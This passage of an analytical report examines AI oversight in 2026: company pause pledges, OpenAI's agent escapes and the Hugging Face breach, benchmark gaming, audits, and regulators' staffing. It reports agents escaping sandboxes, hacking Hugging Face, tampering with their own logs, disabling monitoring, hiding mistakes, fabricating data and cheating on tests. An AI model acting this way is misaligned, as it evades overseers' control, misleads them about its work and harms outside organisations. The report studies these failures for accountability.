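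Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. The argument is coherent, but it depends on an estimate of how much a pause would increase the risk from rivals. Suppose Anthropic's work carries a 1% risk of disaster and a less careful rival's carries a 3% risk, for a total of about 4%. If Anthropic stops and its customers and staff move to the rival, the rival will grow faster and may take more risks. The pause makes the world safer only if the rival's risk stays below about 4%. Nobody can measure these risks, and the company estimating them stands to lose money by pausing.

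A company that pauses only when it is well ahead will also seldom have to consider pausing, because the lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts only about seven weeks. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would be under any pressure to stop at a given time.

The change has a reasonable defence. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first, and outsiders could learn more from detailed risk reports than from an untested pledge. But a pledge to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is expensive. Without a rule agreed beforehand, of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe, Anthropic must now assess its rivals afresh each time it decides whether to pause.

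Commitments also depend on people to carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and insists that the team still exists. A reorganisation does not necessarily weaken the work, and outsiders cannot tell from job titles whether it did.

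### When companies did stop

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, even though the incentive models predict that a company in a close race will be reluctant to do so. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause several months earlier.

| Company | What it stopped or held back | When | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach | From 25 July | The breach |
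| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The breach, and signs that its next model had dangerous hacking skills |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its own test breaches |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September | An agent's escape on 20 September |
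| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October | Shelved by 28 September | Poor results in internal tests |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked it to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

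These decisions were expensive because training runs occupy costly computers and rivals did not stop at the same time. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that the company had also assigned a quarter of its production engineers to work only on security. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation, dates the move to August. This record is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for AI companies to stop.

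Most of the pauses, however, followed harm to someone outside the company, when the warnings were already public and attorneys general were asking questions. These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop after an accident, but weaker evidence of how they respond to an ambiguous alert that no outsider knows about. In the best-documented case of that kind, on 27 June, OpenAI chose not to pause.

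OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in the companies' favour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. The company appears to have found the problem in its own tests and given up a planned launch. It was under intense scrutiny at the time, so it is unclear whether it would have made the same choice a year earlier. By November there were also reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been delayed, but according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the security incidents.

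Detection also seems to have improved. When an agent reached the internet during a training run in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to the breach. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

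The September result is more persuasive than the replay because the monitors faced a new event. The replay tested them on the July incident, which OpenAI had already used to make them better at recognising that kind of behaviour. Both figures come from OpenAI, however, and a fast alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, a disclosure that California's attorney general later cited, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

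OpenAI's leaders dispute that holding models back is always safer. Altman argues that some risks appear only when people use a system in the real world, so making it safe requires releasing it in stages. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the most frightening option would be to build a system in isolation and switch it on only when finished. Experience with other technologies partly supports them, since nobody can plan for every use. But the Hugging Face breach happened before release, during a test from which the company had removed some of its usual safeguards. Gradual release does not protect outsiders from models still in testing, so developers that practise it need secure tests as much as any others.

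### The incidents nobody has counted

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public record at the time omitted about two-thirds of the incidents the company knew about.

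The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* stresses that no court has tested the allegations in California's complaint against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. Altman rejects the state's description, though he called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake. An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

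That reply has some merit, because the company that looks hardest for incidents can appear worse in a count of disclosed ones. Suppose agents escape 100 times a year at each of two companies. One has good monitors and finds 80 escapes, while the other finds 20. If both publish everything they find, the first company will look four times as dangerous. If the second publishes only the five cases in which a victim complained, the gap will be wider. The table of delays has the same weakness, since a company that never discovers a breach will not appear in it.

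Pressure also affects which cases become public. Hugging Face revealed its own break-in before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI has been notifying other organisations that its agents affected, and the California complaint alleges that there are dozens of them and that most of these cases had never become public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company described six further incidents and a new process for staff to report problems internally. In these incidents, models hid mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). This disclosure was more voluntary, since OpenAI could have kept such behaviour to itself, but it came two months into a public controversy, and OpenAI chose which incidents to describe.

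The most serious gap in these records is that nobody outside the companies knows how often staff noticed a warning, stopped a test and prevented harm. The decision on 27 June was a rare lapse if OpenAI's responders had handled 500 alerts correctly in the first half of 2026, but normal practice if they had waved through most alerts of that kind. The published incidents are consistent with both possibilities, which call for very different remedies.

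A company could settle the question by publishing quarterly figures on how many serious alerts it received, how many led staff to stop the activity and how long that took, including cases that caused no harm. The same rules would probably need to apply to its competitors, or the most open company would again look the worst. The courts are another source of such figures. Bonta's office wants detailed answers about the 80 incidents and complains that OpenAI has so far sent mostly public material and redacted letters. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order the company to hand over its internal messages, which might explain why the on-call staff let the test run.

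## Tests and audits of AI systems

Tests and audits let overseers look for problems before an incident happens. Overseers who rely on incident reports learn of a problem only afterwards, and only if somebody discloses it. The usual test of an AI model is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In an audit, somebody examines a system, or a company's claims about it, and reports to others. Customers, investors and regulators read the results, so companies have a reason to make them look good.

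### Twenty-seven attempts at one score

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. Anyone can submit a question and vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Its designers wanted to avoid the weakness of fixed benchmarks, whose questions developers can learn in advance.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model, see how each one scored and publish only the best result. The public did not know they had this advantage. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

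Because scores depend partly on luck, this helps a company even if its versions are all equally good. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will on average score about 20 points above its true quality, and the higher-scoring of two about 6 points above.

Trying many versions is normal product development, and since versions differ in quality, the one with the top score tends to be a better model. The harm comes from publishing one score without disclosing the number of attempts, because readers who knew about the 27 attempts could adjust for them.

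The same companies also collected more of the users' questions and votes, because the Arena showed closed commercial models to users more often than openly available ones and removed fewer of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that even a limited amount of extra Arena data could improve a model's result by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. That is the largest gain they report, not a typical one, and it would take a model from winning 20% of its comparisons to about 42%.

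*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more broadly that rankings like this measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, and reveal much less about how it handles long tasks with serious consequences. The Arena findings show what companies will do to improve a score that the public watches, which is relevant to any safety score that becomes equally prominent. They don't show that any model is dangerous, because the Arena is not a safety test.

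### Wrong answer keys and models that cheat

A score can also mislead when nobody has tried to game it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated checks to test whether models can repair faults in real software. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that could reject a correct repair. Those roughly 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share of flawed problems could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI also found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, were broken.

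Flawed checks lower some models' scores more than others and can reward memory over skill. Suppose a check accepts a repair only if it uses a particular name that the problem never mentions. A skilled model that chooses another name fails, while a model that saw the original repair during training may remember the name and pass. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, because it sells some of the models they rank. But other engineers can verify its claims about the flaws by examining the same problems.

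Models can also cheat on tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

A modest amount of cheating can produce a range that wide. Suppose a model completes 45% of the tasks that take a person 20 hours without cheating, and another 15% by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model completes fewer than half of these tasks, so its estimate is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it completes 60%, and the estimate rises above 20 hours, possibly beyond the longest task in the test. In that case the testers must extrapolate, and small differences in the results can change the estimate enormously.

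Which figure is more useful depends on the question. An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking may learn more from the runs in which the model cheated, because defeating a scoring system takes skill. If only one figure were published, either the employer or the regulator would lack useful information.

The July breach of Hugging Face began with this kind of cheating. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents found a way within hours to produce the answer to any task in the test. They spent nearly all their remaining effort trying to get the automated scorer to accept those answers as legitimately earned, including by tampering with the logs of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

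Requiring companies to disclose every attempt would help with private testing, and a second team can check a benchmark for faulty problems, but neither measure would have stopped these agents. Testers facing such a model need to examine what it did as well as its score, and to keep the records where it cannot alter them.

### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that better tests can reduce these problems but never eliminate them. The organisations that build AI models and those that test them face the same competitive pressures, and developers arrange much of their work around the tests. Scores therefore improve faster than the qualities they are supposed to measure. This is Goodhart's law, with the addition that an AI model may adapt to a test without anybody deciding that it should, whereas a teacher has to understand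 an exam before she can teach to it.

Gasser and colleagues' main comparison is with Volkswagen. In 2015 American regulators learned that the company's engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could deliberately build a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them, but Gasser and colleagues think the greater risk is that a model will learn to do this without instructions.

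They overstate how automatic this is when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a test, and people decide what to train it on next. In one of their own examples, OpenAI inadvertently mixed benchmark questions into GPT-4's training data, which was a human failure in handling data. Meta's 27 versions were the company's choice. The Hugging Face agents fit the claim better, since they shared what they learned about the scorer while the test was running. The distinction matters because a fine or a disclosure rule can change what a company chooses to do, but has no obvious effect on a model that has already learned to cheat.

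Gasser and colleagues recommend replacing a single combined score with several measures that constrain one another, and giving every major test an expiry date unless somebody shows that it still works. An expiry date may remove the incentive to game a test or only slow the test's decay, depending on how much gaming costs. Suppose a flattering score is worth 1 unit of money a month to a company, and preparing a model specially for the test costs 6. If the test stays in use for two years, the preparation pays for itself four times over. If the test expires after five months, the company loses money by preparing. But if automated training cuts the cost of preparation to 1, the test would have to expire within a month to prevent gaming. The essay's central worry is how easily models can adapt, and the more easily they do, the less an expiry date achieves.

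The replacement must also differ enough from the old test that earlier preparation is useless. But if scores rise in the year the test changes, regulators cannot tell whether the models became safer or the test got easier. Running both tests side by side for a few months would help, but it would cost more.

Using several measures also makes a test harder to game. Gasser and colleagues give the example of a hiring system measured separately on how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs consistently across kinds of applicant. A developer who improved the first measure by copying a firm's past hiring decisions might do worse on the second, which a single combined score could hide.

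Using several measures works only when a trick that defeats one doesn't defeat the others. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested, so regulators who measured five more pollutants in the same laboratory would have been fooled on those too. They needed to measure the same car in ordinary use. Similarly, an AI model that can detect when it is being evaluated could do well on every safety test. As in the multitask model, a developer also still has little reason to work on anything the tests don't cover.

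Both remedies therefore mostly slow the decay, and remove the incentive to game a test only where gaming it costs more than the score is worth. A third proposal is to create bodies whose main job is to check the tests themselves. This could do more, because a company would gain less from a misleading score if somebody were likely to expose it. Gasser and colleagues suggest that these bodies watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores or improvements on a test that do not show up in real use. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, to guard against capture, but leave other researchers to work out who should run and protect these institutions.

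Tests need independent checks even when nobody is cheating. In 1990 NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope with a misshapen mirror, which had passed its tests because the measuring instruments were badly calibrated and there was no effective independent check. Blurred images revealed the mistake within weeks. An AI system that wrongly rejects loan applicants produces no such obvious sign of error, so somebody has to look for its mistakes after release.

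### What happens after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found that companies now commonly test AI systems before release, but that methods for monitoring them afterwards are immature and practitioners do not yet share a vocabulary.

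Checking whether an AI system still works is difficult partly for technical reasons. A company needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and these may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. Several companies may also share responsibility for one product without any of them seeing all of it. The developer of a model often doesn't know what its customers use it for, and the customers cannot see how it works. One workshop participant pointed out that user feedback is biased too, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

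Participants said that companies have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it, and little reason to report incidents at all. A company that publishes details of its data may expose itself to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Bureaucracy can also delay research. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study that was formally exempt from review. Another asked how anybody could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many fail to comply.

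Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. This list could make vague assurances easier to challenge. For example, a company that tracks only outages can truthfully say it monitors its AI system, but that would not show whether the system gives biased answers.

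The workshops are better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are. Participants spoke anonymously, the researchers worked from notes, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most.

Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after release, according to a widely repeated figure. It rests on a single count, at least two years old, from a review that Muralidharan and colleagues published in 2024. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the figure in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, which Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite for it in *The Watchtower Imperative*. Williams and Scurrell also give 9% as the share of small firms that actively monitor the AI systems they use, but that figure comes from an unrelated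 survey.

Muralidharan and colleagues looked at approval documents, but a maker may monitor its device without mentioning a monitoring plan there, or may file a plan and never carry it out. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance has since advised manufacturers to have such a plan, and they must already report serious injuries and malfunctions.

Those reports should show whether the lack of plans does any harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of every such device cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.2% of the devices had recorded adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than for other devices approved through the same process. On their own, these numbers suggest that AI devices are relatively safe.

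*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found large amounts of missing data in the FDA's database of adverse events, and many entries that were vague, misleading or wrong. The database contained nothing about some of the most important risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients a device would be used on. If a scanner's software misses a tumour, the doctor may assume that the tumour was too small to see and so not report a failure. A low rate of reported harm could therefore mean either that the devices are safe or that hospitals rarely recognise the devices' failures, and the records do not show which.

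### New York's hiring audits

New York City has one of the few laws that require outside audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that auditors calculate how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compare the rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. An employer can meet the law's main requirements with a poor ratio and keep using the tool, though it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

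In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found that only 18 had published one. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, and one that decides it doesn't is not required to publish an audit.

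The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, later reviewed how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

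These were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures do not mean that more than half the companies broke the law. But the gap between 1 and 17 is hard to explain as a difference of opinion, especially since the agency had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the agency had checked employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that posted nothing attracted less attention.

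The agency relied mainly on complaints to find the others. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Suppose 1,000 candidates lose a job because of a biased tool. If 2% suspect the tool and call the hotline, only five of their 20 calls will reach the agency at that rate. Officials who see five complaints may sincerely conclude that employers are behaving well.

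The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of bias audits. It declined to research why it receives so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Better complaint handling will help only candidates who already suspect a tool, and as in Prendergast's model, officials who wait for complaints will miss violations that candidates don't notice.

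The penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored one requirement for a full year could owe about $550,000. But if its chance of getting caught were only 1%, the expected penalty would be about $5,500, which may be less than the cost of an audit.

### Six days at OpenAI

No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how its agents had behaved. According to METR (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents, how OpenAI ran its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered the investigators' computing costs.

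METR had publicly asked for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

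OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and let them talk to staff. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not repeat the situation with small changes to see what else the model would have done.

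Six days was also too short for three people to read the evidence. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 194 hours, but three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, including one that had taken part in the breach. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the team did not believe that agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

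A reviewer can mislead without lying. One agent in the breach used stolen credentials and gave its change to Hugging Face's files a harmless-looking description. The AI system that summarised the episode for the investigators failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed in that case, but they could not check every summary.

Critics objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to remove material from the report. They also argued that investigators who want access to the next incident have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Access would then influence investigators much as a fee would, or as the prospect of an industry job would influence a regulator, so an auditor who refuses payment can still depend on the client.

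METR called the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation", and there is a reasonable case for that view. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. Their 91-page report corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. It also includes many unflattering findings about OpenAI's models, which is some evidence against the charge of leniency.

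The report is less useful for judging OpenAI's managers. On 27 June, ten days before the period under investigation, the on-call staff decided to let the tests continue. An inquiry into the 737 MAX with similar terms could have examined the flight-control software in detail without investigating who at Boeing knew about the failed simulator test.

### Who picks, pays and checks

The Gujarat experiment suggests four questions to ask about any audit: who picks the auditor, who pays, who controls what the auditor can see, and who checks the work afterwards. The table applies them to the audits in New York and at OpenAI, and to the voluntary White House accord.

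| Audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A common fund | The plant must admit the auditor | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings |
| New York hiring law | The employer or its software supplier | Usually the same company | The same company | The city agency, rarely and not very thoroughly |
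| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covered the computing | OpenAI | Nobody with the same access |
| White House accord | Apparently each company | Probably each company | Probably each company | A board committee reads the reports, but there is no common method |

New York's law makes audits compulsory, whereas OpenAI could have refused to admit METR's investigators. But New York's auditors depend on fees from the companies that choose them, as Gujarat's did under the old rules. METR's investigators did not depend on such fees, and they probably had more reason to protect their reputation for independence.

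Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That would address the lack of time, because an evaluator who stays for months can trace a problem to its origin. It could also make bias more likely. Participants in the experiment by Moore and colleagues favoured an imaginary client after about an hour, and an embedded evaluator would work alongside a real one. Having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests would offer some protection, provided the company didn't choose both evaluators.

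Williams and Scurrell, who have both tested models as members of OpenAI's network of outside testers, want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess. They also want formal accreditation and duties to report findings to be settled before a system is released. They acknowledge that audits can become a ritual that produces documents without improving safety, and New York's experience suggests that a legal requirement alone does not prevent this.

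A company that volunteers for a thorough audit risks looking worse than a rival that admits no auditors, just as it does when it discloses more incidents. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". Under such rules, an honest company would no longer look worse than a secretive one, but a government would need enough skilled staff to tell a good audit from a bad one.

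## The capacity of government bodies that oversee AI

Governments can enforce rules on AI only if they employ people who understand the technology and can act on what they find. Staffing records show roughly how many such people there are. Government auditors can report whether an agency carried out its duties, but they seldom know how much harm it caught or missed.

### A small unit in Brussels

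On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A3, a unit of the Commission's AI Office, checks how developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico's reporting, calls A3 the world's first permanent body for enforcing binding rules on such models. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, order extra safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

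Counts of the safety unit's staff range from about 35 to 37. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, tportal gives 37, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives about 35, out of roughly 145 people in the whole AI Office. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was taking on an additional 38 people to monitor AI companies. These were probably the existing team rather than new staff, unless they joined other parts of the office, because *The New York Times* still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

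Hiring has been slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match salaries at AI companies. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing for its new powers. Dagens PS reports that the work will probably need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report on their open letter. To grow from 36 to 160 in four years, the unit would have to add about 31 people a year. If 15% of its staff also left each year, it would need to hire about 45 a year, more than it employs now.

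Headcount measures what a government puts into oversight, but a bigger unit may not detect more false claims. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims about the safety of their models and 100 are false. A unit of 36 people who read the companies' own documents might check 720 claims, 72 of them false, and recognise one in ten of the false ones, or about 7. A unit of 12 people who test the models directly might check only 120 claims, 12 of them false, but recognise four in five of the false ones, or about 10.

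The EU's position is closer to the first unit's than its legal powers suggest. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including those about test results and the computing power a company used.

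The unit has nonetheless moved quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urges the Commission to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

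A questionnaire is a sensible first step for a small team, but it relies on each company to count its own incidents. The Commission can check the answers by interviewing a company's staff and through the confidential channel it has set up for whistleblowers. The AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, though, and a larger team would not close that gap, which the Hugging Face breach exposed.

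The choice of which problems to pursue also matters more when the staff is small. AI Founders expects the unit to act mainly on complaints, and agencies that rely on complaints tend to miss harm that nobody recognises. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. Her warning is reasonable, but with 36 people, every investigation of a biased model leaves less time to investigate a model that can break into other companies.

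### Duties that agencies did not know they had

The United States has no equivalent of this unit. Congress and successive presidents have instead given AI duties to existing agencies, many of which did not carry them out. In 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that agencies had met the requirements of one law and two executive orders on AI. They found it for fewer than 40% of the requirements, and 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a plan identifying their authority to regulate AI. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the share of requirements met was probably higher. Neither Congress nor the public could easily check.

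Some agencies did not know about their duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, recommended in December 2023 that the White House science office tell agencies whether they had regulatory duties under one of these orders. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that the science office disagreed. It accepted that it had to decide which agencies the order covered, but pointed out that nothing required it to inform them. An agent usually knows more about its task than the principal that assigned it, but here the science office knew more than some of the agencies.

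Agencies also fail to learn from one another. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Officials had trouble finding experts, writing contract terms and testing systems early. The White House budget office had told agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned, but all four said they were not ready to, because their policies did not require anyone to record lessons. Without shared records, a department could sign a contract that gives it no right to test a tool after an update, even if another department had already discovered the same problem in its own contract.

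GAO warns that the 13 purchases do not represent federal buying in general. The finding that policies are missing is firmer because it applies to each agency as a whole. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Its Responsible AI Division helps project teams apply six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, that call for oversight, testing and continuous monitoring. The division can advise teams but cannot stop a project. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of this work, said that the memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

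The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), an account of GAO's report of 14 October. Three people for 300 projects means at least 100 each. A full staff of ten would still have had 30 each, so the division depends on the project teams to do most of the work.

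A council that brings those teams together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter setting how often it should meet, so GAO thought the meetings could lapse again.

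GAO also surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one AI project, such as a tool for identifying targets or processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using the system in the field, four said its requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, when not knowing about later monitoring is more excusable. Ten projects are also too few to show how common these problems are across the others. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

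The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out, so older recommendations are a better test of whether it follows through. In March 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon define who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI, and the Pentagon agreed. In October 2026, 55 months later, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out what appears to be the same recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO made a second request about its December 2023 recommendation that the Pentagon put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce. Until the department knows who its AI specialists are, it cannot easily move any of them into the seven empty posts.

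### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that judges whether new weapons of every kind work before troops receive them, reports its findings independently of the people who build and buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. The department expected to save $300 million a year.

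The cut in authorised posts was 76%, but some of those posts were vacant. The office employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, so a reduction to 30 civilians would have cut its civilian staff by 63%. By September 2025 it had recovered to 45 posts. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after several years of little change.

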